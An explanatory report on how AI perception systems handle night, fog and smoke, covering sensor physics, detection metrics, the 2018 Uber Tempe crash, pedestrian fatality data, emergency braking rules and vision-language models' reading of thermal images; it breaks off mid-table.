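# AI perception in night driving, smoke and drone operation: errors, hazards and safety assurance

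## What cameras, thermal cameras, radar and lidar record when visibility is poor

AI perception uses trained models to turn sensor readings into a description of a machine's surroundings, such as where the road runs and whether a person is standing on it. Carmakers build it into emergency braking and self-driving systems, rescue services use it on drones, and railway engineers study it for level crossings. Most of the models were trained on ordinary colour photographs. Night, fog, glare and smoke remove information before any model runs, and later processing cannot recover it, although the model may still produce an answer. The loss depends on the type of sensor, its wavelength and the size of the particles in the air.

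### What each sensor measures

An ordinary camera records visible light, with wavelengths of about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres (a micrometre, µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre). Nearly all of it is light from the sun, street lamps or headlights that has reflected off objects. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes how this light passes through the lens and a mosaic of colour filters to a light-sensitive chip, whose output goes to an image signal processor that rebuilds full colour and balances bright and dark areas. At night the chip receives little light, so the camera must either expose for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify a weak signal along with its noise. An oncoming headlight can saturate part of the chip, leaving no detail in the pixels around the lamp.

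*A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) puts the near infrared at 0.7 to 1.4 µm and the long-wave infrared at 8 to 15 µm (most authors write 8 to 14). A near-infrared camera, much like an ordinary one, records reflected light, often from a lamp whose light people cannot see, and its pictures resemble black-and-white photographs. A thermal camera records the long-wave radiation that everything at everyday temperatures emits, so it needs no lamp and works just as well in total darkness.

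Lidar and radar supply their own illumination. A lidar sends out laser light, usually at 0.905 or 1.55 µm, and most models time the reflection. A pulse reflected from an object 60 m away returns after 400 billionths of a second. Thousands of such measurements form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional sketch of nearby surfaces. Automotive radar works similarly, using radio waves at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and also measures speed. Its waves are about 4 mm long, much longer than lidar's, so it captures less detail. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) reports that radar may merge two close objects into one and may overlook small ones, possibly even a child. Radar can also produce a false alarm when an echo bounces off a wall or barrier on its way back, creating a "ghost" target where the road is empty.

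| Sensor | Darkness | Glare | Rain | Fog | Dust and smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible camera | Needs lamps; noise and blur | Loses detail around the light | Drops on the lens blur and distort | Loses contrast quickly with distance | Much as in fog |
| Near-infrared camera | Works with its own lamp | Much as a visible camera | Much as a visible camera | Little better than visible | Little better than visible in dense smoke |
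| Thermal camera | No effect | Little effect from headlights | Evens out surface temperatures | Better than visible in light fog; poor in dense fog | Good through fine, cool smoke; worse in coarse dust |
| Lidar | No effect | Sunlight can add noise | Weaker returns and false points | Weaker returns and false points | Weaker returns and false points |
| Radar | No effect | No effect | Weaker echoes and clutter in heavy rain | Almost no effect | Little effect, unless dirt coats the cover |

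Review articles grade how well each sensor works in poor visibility. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) rates cameras and lidar "poor" in fog and radar "high", and *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates them similarly for bad weather in general. The grades are a fair first guide, but they leave out the thickness of the fog and the distance to the object, which determine how well a sensor works in any real case.

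### How fog removes contrast

Fog hides an object in two ways at once. Its droplets scatter light from the object out of the camera's line of view, and they scatter daylight from everywhere else into it. Meteorologists call the second contribution airlight. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) gives the standard equation for the brightness I of one pixel:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

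Here J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance in metres and t is the share of light that gets through. The extinction coefficient β expresses how quickly the fog removes light, per metre. An object on the horizon has a background of brightness A, so it differs from that background by (J − A)·t. Divide by A and the result is the law of contrast loss that Koschmieder established in 1924:

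C = C0 exp(−βd)

C0 is the contrast the object has from close by. C is what remains at distance d.

Converting β into a visibility in metres requires choosing how little contrast counts as invisible. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) uses 5% in *Measurement of Visibility*. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.05 gives a visibility V of about 3/β, so fog with 100 m visibility has a β of about 0.03 per metre. This is the middle of the three fog densities that Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulated for a large driving dataset. In that fog, an object 60 m away keeps exp(−0.03 × 60), or about 17%, of its contrast, and an object 30 m away keeps about 41%.

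The 5% threshold is a convention. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) uses 2% instead, which makes V equal to 3.912/β. Fog with "100 m visibility" is thicker by that definition, and the same object at 60 m keeps only about 10% of its contrast. WMO lists proposed thresholds from 0.77% to 20%, and across that range fog with a β of 0.03 would have a visibility anywhere from 54 to 162 m. All of these thresholds describe human eyes, and a detector's own threshold has to be measured.

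Smaller objects also disappear at shorter distances, so WMO asks observers to judge visibility by objects at least half a degree wide. A person half a metre across is slightly narrower than that when seen from 60 m.

Koschmieder's law holds only where the light is uniform along the whole path, which is roughly true in daylight but not under headlights. Headlight beams cross the fog twice, out and back, and the droplets just in front of the car scatter the most light back, so full beam in fog produces a white wall. Panwar and colleagues applied the daylight equation to all their camera images, half of which show night scenes, so the night half is probably less realistic. Lamps follow a different rule, in which the distance at which a lamp stays visible depends on how bright it is. A tail light can therefore show through fog that completely hides an unlit person standing next to it.

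Lidar light also crosses the fog twice, so the strength of its return is multiplied by exp(−2βd). In the worked example, a reflection from 60 m arrives with under 3% of its clear-air strength, if the fog dims the laser as much as it dims visible light. Droplets close to the sensor also reflect the laser. Where their echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar records a point in mid-air, nearer than the object. Panwar and colleagues included both effects in their simulated lidar data but left the radar data unchanged, on the ground that fog hardly affects radar.

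### Why particle size decides what gets through

That exemption depends on the ratio of wavelength to particle size. A wave much longer than the particles in its path passes almost undisturbed, which is called Rayleigh scattering. When the wavelength is similar to the particle size or shorter, scattering is strong, and physicists calculate it with Mie theory. Fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 µm. Visible light, at 0.5 µm, has a shorter wavelength than any of these droplets is wide, while a 4 mm radar wave is a hundred times longer than the largest. Raindrops can be a millimetre or more across, so they scatter radar more strongly than fog droplets do. In measurements from 1988 that Yan and Bengtsson cite, rain disturbed radar more than any other weather did.

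Thermal cameras detect wavelengths between those used by colour cameras and radar. These wavelengths are much longer than the width of fine smoke particles, which are mostly smaller than a micrometre. In *SmokeSeer*, Jain, Jong and colleagues (2025) calculated the scattering from typical smoke particles and found it negligible between 8 and 14 µm. They also flew a drone with both kinds of camera. In frames taken at about the same moment, smoke covered much of the colour image, while the thermal image showed the structure underneath. They note that smoke right beside the fire is an exception, because it is hot enough to radiate and appears as a bright source in the thermal image. The calculation does not cover coarse ash, blown dust or steam, whose particles can be far larger.

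How well a thermal camera sees through fog depends on the size of the droplets. Rayleigh scattering applies only to droplets much smaller than the wavelength. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) took fog droplets to be 1 to 10 µm across and concluded that Rayleigh scattering generally applies at thermal wavelengths, but the largest of these droplets are as large as the wavelength, and many fogs contain larger ones. Bentz, Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Imaging for Intelligence in Highly Scattering Aerosols*, sprayed six different fogs into a test chamber at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Distilled water gave droplets averaging 1.6 µm. Water as salty as the sea gave two populations of droplets, one averaging about 3 µm and the other about 23 µm, a pattern that resembles coastal fog.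 A thermal camera should work well in the first fog and much less well in the second. Visibility in metres describes visible light, so it does not by itself give the range of a thermal camera.

Judd, Thornton and Richards (2019), in *Automotive sensing*, compared sensors in a fog chamber and found that light-to-moderate fog harmed long-wave thermal imaging significantly less than it harmed a visible camera, two cameras in shorter infrared bands and a low-resolution lidar. Their data were qualitative, so they give no detection range, and the finding does not cover dense fog. A representative of Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, makes a broader claim in Sandia National Laboratories' *Testing sensors in fog to make future transportation safer*, saying that these cameras accurately detect pedestrians "in most fog". This is a manufacturer's summary, and readers would need to know the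 droplet size and distance before relying on it. In its own explainer, *Can Thermal Imaging See Through Fog and Rain?*, the company treats the answer as dependent on the infrared band.

Lidar might also benefit from longer wavelengths. In *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026), a lidar operating at 3 to 3.7 µm detected a steel target through dense fog in which a 1.55 µm lidar recorded only noise. This was a laboratory test with the target 1.62 m away, so it does not show that the lidar would work on a road.

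### How a thermal image forms

The brightness of a surface in a thermal image depends on its temperature and its emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how well it radiates compared with a perfect emitter. Colour has no effect. Lane markings, for example, show up because paint and asphalt radiate differently (Qazi, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *T-CLIP*). A running engine and a cold one look alike in an ordinary image but different in a thermal one. At around 27 °C, a difference of one degree changes the radiation at 10 µm by about 1.6%, and thermal cameras form images from differences of this size.

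A person therefore stands out only if they are warmer or cooler than whatever is behind them. Bare skin is usually above 30 °C, but the outside of a winter coat may be barely warmer than the air. The background's temperature also changes. Asphalt can be hotter than skin on a summer afternoon and far colder before dawn, so at some point between the two temperatures must match. Engineers call this thermal crossover. It typically happens twice a day, some time after sunrise and again around or after sunset, and it can last longer under cloud, when temperatures change slowly. C0 in the contrast law is then close to zero, so the person is hard to distinguish from the background even in perfectly clear air.

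Window glass blocks long-wave infrared, so a thermal camera pointed at a window records the temperature of the pane and some reflected heat, but not a person behind it. Carmakers therefore have to mount these cameras outside an ordinary windscreen. Rain cools most surfaces towards the same temperature, which removes background detail such as kerbs and road markings from the image. It does not always hide people, since Qazi and colleagues describe warm objects contrasting more strongly with the cool surface of a wet road at night. Soaked clothing reduces this contrast. A wet road can also reflect a person's heat, so that a second, inverted figure appears below the real one.

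A thermal camera's sensor may distinguish many thousands of levels of radiation, but a standard image file holds only 256 shades, so a function called automatic gain control spreads the range in view across those shades. In a simple camera viewing a scene that runs from 5 to 35 °C, a person ten degrees warmer than the grass behind them differs from it by about 85 shades. If a flame at 300 °C enters the frame, the same 256 shades have to cover 295 degrees, and the difference falls to about 9. Better cameras allocate the shades in ways that reduce this effect but don't remove it, and a model that receives only the finished picture cannot undo it.

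A thermal camera records one value per pixel, and any colours in the picture come from a palette that software applies afterwards. A person at the same temperature may be white in one palette, black in another and orange in a third. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) notes that public datasets mostly supply these "false-colour" pictures and rarely the underlying measurements. Models trained on ordinary photographs can misread the pictures. In *Enhanced Vision-Language Models for Diverse Sensor Understanding* (Chung, Yu and colleagues, 2024), one model, when questioned, attributed thermal brightness to reflected sunlight.

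### From sensor to action

After a sensor takes a reading, electronics turn it into an image or point cloud, and a model interprets that. Other software tracks objects from frame to frame and predicts where they will go, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller moves the steering and brakes. Many vehicles combine data from several sensors at some point in this process. An error at any step passes to the later ones, usually without being marked as an error. In fog, errors can occur even when every component is working properly. Possenti and colleagues note that engineers apply one safety standard, ISO 26262, to malfunctions and another, ISO 21448, to equipment that works as built but is not good enough for the conditions.

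Several kinds of model can interpret the sensor data. The narrowest is a detector, which marks where objects such as people or cars are in an image and gives each mark a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) describes a detector for thermal images, designed to find children and other short pedestrians in low visibility. It also notes that thermal images lack colour and texture, and that developers have fewer of them to train on.

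A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of data, here usually images or video together with text. One that answers questions about images or describes them in words is a vision-language model (VLM). If it also outputs movements, such as a path for a car or a reach for a robot arm, it is a vision-language-action model (VLA). After a failure, an engineer can compare a detector's list of detections with the scene. A VLA may produce a path directly from pixels without such a list, and the path alone does not show whether the model detected a person at the roadside.

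### Recall, precision and the confidence threshold

Developers judge a detector mainly by its recall, the share of the people present that it finds, and its precision, the share of its marks that are correct. If a set of night images contains 20 people and the detector makes 18 marks, 16 on people and 2 on bushes, its recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and its precision is 16 out of 18, or 89%.

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a mark. With a lower threshold, the detector in this example might make 30 marks, 19 of them on people, which would raise recall to 95% and reduce precision to 63%. In a car, the extra false marks could cause more unnecessary braking, for bushes for example, so developers have a reason to keep the threshold high. Fog and darkness tend to lower the scores of real people. If a person's score falls from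 0.55 to 0.45, a system with a threshold of 0.5 no longer reports that person.

Measuring recall also requires knowing that there were 20 people, which is harder in poor visibility. Panwar and colleagues labelled a vehicle in their dataset only if at least five simulated lidar points landed on it. When they checked the labels against the simulator's own record of the scene, the labels covered 99% or more of the vehicles within about 40 m but 87.8% overall, and most of the missing ones were far away. Missing an unlabelled vehicle doesn't lower a detector's score, and finding one may count as a false alarm. They could run this check because the simulator keeps a complete record of the scene. On a real road at night, labellers often work from the same dim images as the model.

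### Who takes over when the system cannot continue

The consequences of failing to detect a person depend partly on who is responsible for watching the road. The usual terms come from standard J3016 of SAE International, an engineering society, which sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 to 5. Systems up to level 2 are driver assistance, which may steer, brake and accelerate at the same time, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over at any moment, with or without a warning.

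The standard uses the term "automated driving" from level 3 upwards, because at those levels the system monitors the road while it is switched on. At level 3, the person may look away but must take over when the system alerts them. Only level 4 and 5 systems must provide their own fallback, which means reaching a minimal risk condition, such as a stop off the road, without help from anyone inside. Level 4 systems do this within stated conditions of road, speed and weather, and level 5 systems would do it wherever a human could drive.

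Level 2 driving relies on the driver as a backup, but fog makes that backup weaker because human eyes detect the same visible light as an ordinary camera. In the worked example, a person 60 m away has 17% of the usual contrast for both the driver and the camera.

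## When a perception error becomes dangerous: pedestrians at night

Safety engineers distinguish between error, hazard and harm. An error is a difference between the scene and the system's description of it, such as a detector missing a person 60 m away. The car will hit that person only if nothing detects them in the next second or two. A hazard is a situation in which someone will get hurt unless something intervenes, such as a car heading for a pedestrian at 45 mph with no braking planned. Harm is the injury itself. Most errors never become hazards, because most of the people a car passes are on the pavement and stay there.

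### Five kinds of error

A miss occurs when the system fails to detect a person. The planner then treats the lane as empty and maintains the car's speed, so the car reaches the person without slowing unless a driver or another system brakes. The harm follows within seconds on a road, but it can take hours in an aerial search, as rescuers cross the area off the map and move on.

In a late detection, the system correctly detects a pedestrian, but only once the vehicle is too close to stop. A test that scores single images without regard to distance counts this as a success.

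In a classification error, the system locates a pedestrian correctly but labels them as something else, such as a vehicle. The label matters because the software that predicts movement relies on it. Vehicles mostly follow their lane, whereas a person may walk across it.

Misjudging a pedestrian's position can be just as serious. A traffic lane is about 3.5 m wide, so a sideways error of one metre can place the person outside the car's path in the planner's map. An error in distance makes the car brake too late or too early.

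A false alarm, which is a report of an obstacle that does not exist, can make a vehicle brake suddenly in front of other traffic. In 2023 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. False alarms also do harm indirectly. Besides raising the confidence threshold, developers can reduce them by making the system wait for confirmation, which produces more late detections.

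### The time budget at 45 mph

Whether a late detection is too late depends on speed. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 45 mph (about 20 m/s), with firm braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road, the second term, the braking distance, is 400/14, or about 29 m. A delay of half a second adds 10 m, for a total of 39 m. Each further second the system takes to identify what is ahead adds another 20 m.

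As a rule of thumb, low-beam headlights reveal a darkly dressed person at about 50 to 60 m, though the distance varies considerably with the lamps, their aim and the clothing. If the distance is 55 m, the time left to detect and classify the person, plan a response and build up braking force shrinks quickly as speed rises.

| Speed | Braking distance at 7 m/s² | Time left if the person appears at 55 m |
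|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 9 m | 4.1 s |
| 35 mph | 17 m | 2.4 s |
| 45 mph | 29 m | 1.3 s |
| 55 mph | 43 m | 0.5 s |
| 65 mph | 60 m | None; the car cannot stop in time |

Braking slightly too late has large consequences, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. At 45 mph, a car that brakes 1.3 seconds after the person appears stops just in time. If it brakes after 1.5 seconds, it hits them at about 16 mph, and after 2 seconds, at about 31 mph. The risk of death rises steeply with impact speed.

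The budget applies to a camera that depends on headlights. Lidar and radar can detect a person well beyond 55 m, which gives the vehicle several more seconds to react if the rest of the system uses them.

### Why average accuracy does not measure safety

A detector that misses the same pedestrian in every frame is much more likely to lead to a fatal collision than one with the same recall that misses people in random frames. Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 95% on night video, counted frame by frame at ten frames a second. The first misses people in one frame in twenty, at random. Tracking software easily fills a gap of a tenth of a second, in which the car moves only 2 m. The second finds nineteen of twenty people in every frame but never the twentieth, who is wearing dark clothes.

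Recall also gives equal weight to a person on the far pavement and one in the car's lane, and to a miss at 100 m and one at 30 m. It does not measure what happens after a miss either. A miss matters less if the car's radar independently triggers the brakes or the driver is watching the road. To assess safety, an engineer needs to know how long errors last, at what distance they occur, whether they repeatedly affect the same kind of person, and what else can correct them.

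### The Tempe crash of March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a modified Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the vehicle's data. The distances below are calculated from the logged speeds.

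| Seconds before impact | Distance | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 108 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
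| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system first detected the woman when she was more than 100 m away and tracked her until the crash, so it would have scored nearly full marks on a test that checked only whether it had detected an object. But it misclassified her and, as a result, predicted her path incorrectly. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving sideways. It assumed that an object classed as "other" would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB, the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

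At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 0.3 seconds later, that plan was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency.

A second design decision then used up most of the time that remained. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, and it didn't alert the operator when this second began. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the car gently, and the car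 hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Under Uber's own braking limits, the one-second pause mattered less than it may seem. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had 22 m left and needed about 27 m to stop, even if full braking had begun instantly. With the cap on how quickly braking could build up, it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Harder braking would have reduced the impact speed, which might have saved the pedestrian's life, but a comfortable stop was possible only earlier. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car had 50 m left and could have stopped in roughly 42 m without exceeding either limit. It did not stop because the predicted path of the "bicycle" did not cross its own.

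No later safeguard corrected the error. The operator was the main safeguard, but she looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She had looked that way for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors.

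The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off because Volvo and Uber considered it incompatible with the self-driving system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the result is probably optimistic. Still, a car can avoid a collision without stopping completely, as in the 17 successful runs, where slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

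Uber's vehicles had travelled this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Those trips provided plenty of evidence about ordinary traffic there but very little about a person walking a bicycle across the road at night. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when braking can only soften the impact.

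Darkness played a smaller part in the crash than the hour suggests, because the lidar had detected the pedestrian at 100 m. In the forward-camera video she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably further than the video implies. A car relying on such a camera alone would have had about 38 m to detect her and stop. At 45 mph, it would have had to start braking in less than half a second.

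### How many pedestrians die after dark

Most pedestrians killed by drivers in the United States die at night. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association, analyses the federal record of 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024. Where the lighting was known, 76.5% of the deaths occurred after dark (on roads with or without street lamps), 19.9% in daylight and 3.6% at dawn or dusk. Using state counts, which differ slightly from the federal ones, the association projects 6,732 deaths for 2025, a 7% fall. However, fatal pedestrian crashes rose 84% at night and 28% in daytime between 2010 and 2023, according to figures cited in PeopleForBikes' *New Study Highlights Recent Decline in Pedestrian Deaths*.

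The share of pedestrian deaths that happened at night varied with the type of road and the victim's age. It was about 82% on principal arterials, the large through roads where the most pedestrians died, and 55% on local streets. About 87% of victims aged 16 to 44 died at night, compared with roughly half of children under 16 and of people aged 75 or over. Nearly three-quarters of all the deaths happened away from intersections, so the crossing that Uber's software made no allowance for is close to the typical fatal case.

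These figures are shares of deaths. Measuring the danger of walking at night would also require knowing how far people walk in the dark, and Jackson and colleagues point out that no good national figures exist for this. Since most walking is presumably done by day, the risk per mile is probably much higher after dark. Alcohol and speed also contribute to the risk at night, so better sensors could prevent only some of these deaths.

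### How well emergency braking works in the dark

Most new cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver has not reacted to an imminent collision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has found that versions designed to detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crash rates by 27% overall. On dark roads, however, the effect is negligible, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The finding comes from IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino, who compared vehicles with and without the system. RevZilla's *Reflective gear may confuse emergency braking driver aids* quotes her as saying that the odds of a night-time pedestrian crash did not differ between the two groups where there was no artificial light. Her study could have missed a small benefit on such roads. It also describes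 the cars on the road when she collected the data, and carmakers have since been working on night performance because IIHS ratings now emphasise it.

In track tests for a 2025 study, IIHS drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints like those on road workers' uniforms. Researchers repeated the runs with no road lighting, with 10 lux at the crosswalk, and with the federally recommended 20 lux. The Subaru Forester hit the dummy once in all its runs, while the Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table gives the average speed reduction for the Honda and the Mazda on low beams.

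| Car and road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither car slowed at all for the reflective strips, which help human drivers recognise a walking person. IIHS does not know why, but suspects that the moving strips confused the sensors. Lack of light alone cannot explain the failure, because the strips reflect headlights strongly and extra road lighting made no difference. With white clothing, doubling the light made the Honda's result worse. The cars also had enough time to brake, since a car needs only 9 m to stop from 25 mph and the Forester managed to stop in the same conditions.

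An average speed reduction of 50% could mean that the car halved its speed in every run, or that it stopped in half the runs and never braked in the others. Three models are also too few to represent the market. But the CR-V had earned IIHS's second-best grade, "advanced", in an earlier night-time rating, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. A good result with one set of clothes evidently does not guarantee a good result with another. The motoring organisation AAA later tested four cars with a robotic pedestrian and found recent systems promising, although the AASHTO Journal reports that their response to high-visibility clothing was mixed.

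### Crash records of automated vehicles at dawn and dusk

Track tests cover driver assistance in a few set scenes. For more highly automated vehicles in real traffic, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) provides the most widely quoted result on poor light. The study compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that had similar circumstances. Automated driving did better than human drivers in most circumstances, but worse at dawn or dusk, with an odds ratio of 5.25.

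Every vehicle in the data had already crashed, and the study has no count of miles driven in each kind of light, so the odds ratio of 5.25 doesn't show that automated vehicles are five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk. If 4% of human drivers' crashes happened at those hours, that ratio would put the automated share at about 18%. Poor perception in half-light could produce such a difference, but so could a fleet that drives more at those hours, or one that avoids most daytime crashes, so that those at dawn and dusk make up a larger share of the total. The result is a good reason to investigate low sun and fading light, but it is weak evidence about how often these vehicles crash in those conditions, and it isn't specific to pedestrians.

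### The US braking rule and its darkness tests

A US rule would make night performance a legal requirement, but it does not yet bind carmakers. NHTSA issued the rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out its main terms. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 mph. The darkness tests take place on an unlit track, with low beams in some runs and high beams in others, and the car must not touch the dummy.

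In the worked example, a vehicle travelling at 45 mph on low beams has 1.3 seconds before it must be braking fully, so the requirement is demanding but physically possible. Above 45 mph, the rule does not require braking for pedestrians. Traffic usually moves faster than that on interstates, freeways and expressways, which accounted for 16.6% of pedestrian deaths in 2024, over 80% of them after dark.

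Carmakers object that the standard is too demanding. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, and the agency made only small changes in November 2024. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), one change corrected an error in the test with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. The group sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month at the government's request. According to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the industry mainly argues that compliance is practically impossible with available technology and that the rule would make cars brake unpredictably. False alarms, which cause such braking, also led Uber to delay braking in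 Tempe.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 1, 2029 to September 1, 2031 for major carmakers, and from September 2030 to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the change as settled. To justify the delay, NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asks for data on false braking.

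Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. But a car can have the system and still fail in the dark, as the Honda and the Mazda did, so that figure does not rebut NHTSA's point. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* gives better evidence that available technology can meet the rule. It reports that one of the five vehicles NHTSA tested in 2023 passed every test in the standard, while the other four each failed at least two scenarios. FLIR sells thermal cameras to carmakers and has an interest in showing that current sensors fall short, but the full pass does not serve that interest. The vehicle that passed was the smallest and lightest of the five, so its result does not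 settle whether larger vehicles could do the same by 2029.

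## How vision-language models read thermal images

A thermal camera can record a person far beyond the reach of headlights, but a model still has to interpret the image. Some developers want to use vision-language models (VLMs) for this because one VLM can answer many kinds of question without separate training for each. These models learned mostly from ordinary photographs, so a VLM's fluent description of a thermal image may reflect the heat recorded in it or only what such scenes usually contain.

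### What grounding means

An answer is grounded if it depends on what the sensor recorded rather than on what is usual in such scenes. Suppose a VLM is shown a thermal image of a face and gives the skin temperature as 37 °C. If it would give that number for any face, the answer is not grounded, even if it is right. An engineer can test this by changing the image and asking again. A grounded temperature reading falls when the face is colder and stays the same when only the palette changes.

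Reading a thermal image takes three abilities, which an overall score can combine into one number. A model has to name the objects, which it can often do from their outlines. It has to interpret the heat signal, for example to work out which of two parked cars has just been driven. If people are going to check its answers, it also has to give a reason based on that signal, such as a bonnet brighter than the road around it. A model can recognise a car without detecting that its engine is warm. It can also identify the recently driven car but justify the choice by the car's colour, which a thermal camera doesn't record.

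### Why ordinary photographs teach the wrong expectations

In a photograph taken at night, a bright patch is usually a lamp or something a lamp is shining on, but in a thermal image it may be a tyre, a chimney or a person. A thermal image can also show what looks like the shadow of a car after the car has gone, because a car parked in a sunny space leaves a cool patch on the asphalt when it drives away.

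Captions add to the problem because people describe photographs by colour and texture. CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a text matches an image, was trained on captioned photographs from the web. Qazi and colleagues tested it on 2,252 thermal images of roads. For each image, CLIP ranked all the captions, and it put the right one first for 0.3% of the images, compared with about 0.04% expected by chance. The researchers also prompted an image generator that uses CLIP's text component for an infrared picture of a road with lane markings, and the results often resembled ordinary photographs in false colours.

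*RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, 2025), an early test of VLMs, found a similar weakness. It asked 19 models 1,624 yes/no questions about 29 scenes in homes and industrial plants, each shown in a photograph and a matching thermal image. GPT-4o correctly answered 84% of the questions about the photographs but only 61% of those that involved the thermal image, where guessing would give 50%.

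The study is better known for a stricter measure, under which a model passes only if it correctly answers all four questions about one skill in one scene. No model reached 18% on this measure with thermal images. The best one answered 67% of single questions correctly, and if its errors were independent, it would get all four right about 20% of the time. The strict score is therefore less alarming than it looks. All 19 models tested are also now old.

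### What models can read: ThermEval

ThermEval, a benchmark that Shrivastava and colleagues released in February 2026, tests in more detail whether models read the heat itself. It contains about 55,000 questions, and the researchers ran it on 25 models. Some images come from existing street datasets. For others, the researchers recorded 35 volunteers with a camera that saved the temperature of every pixel, so they could check the models' answers against measurements.

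| Task | People | Best open VLM | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish a thermal image from a photograph | 97% | 100% | Not reported | 100% |
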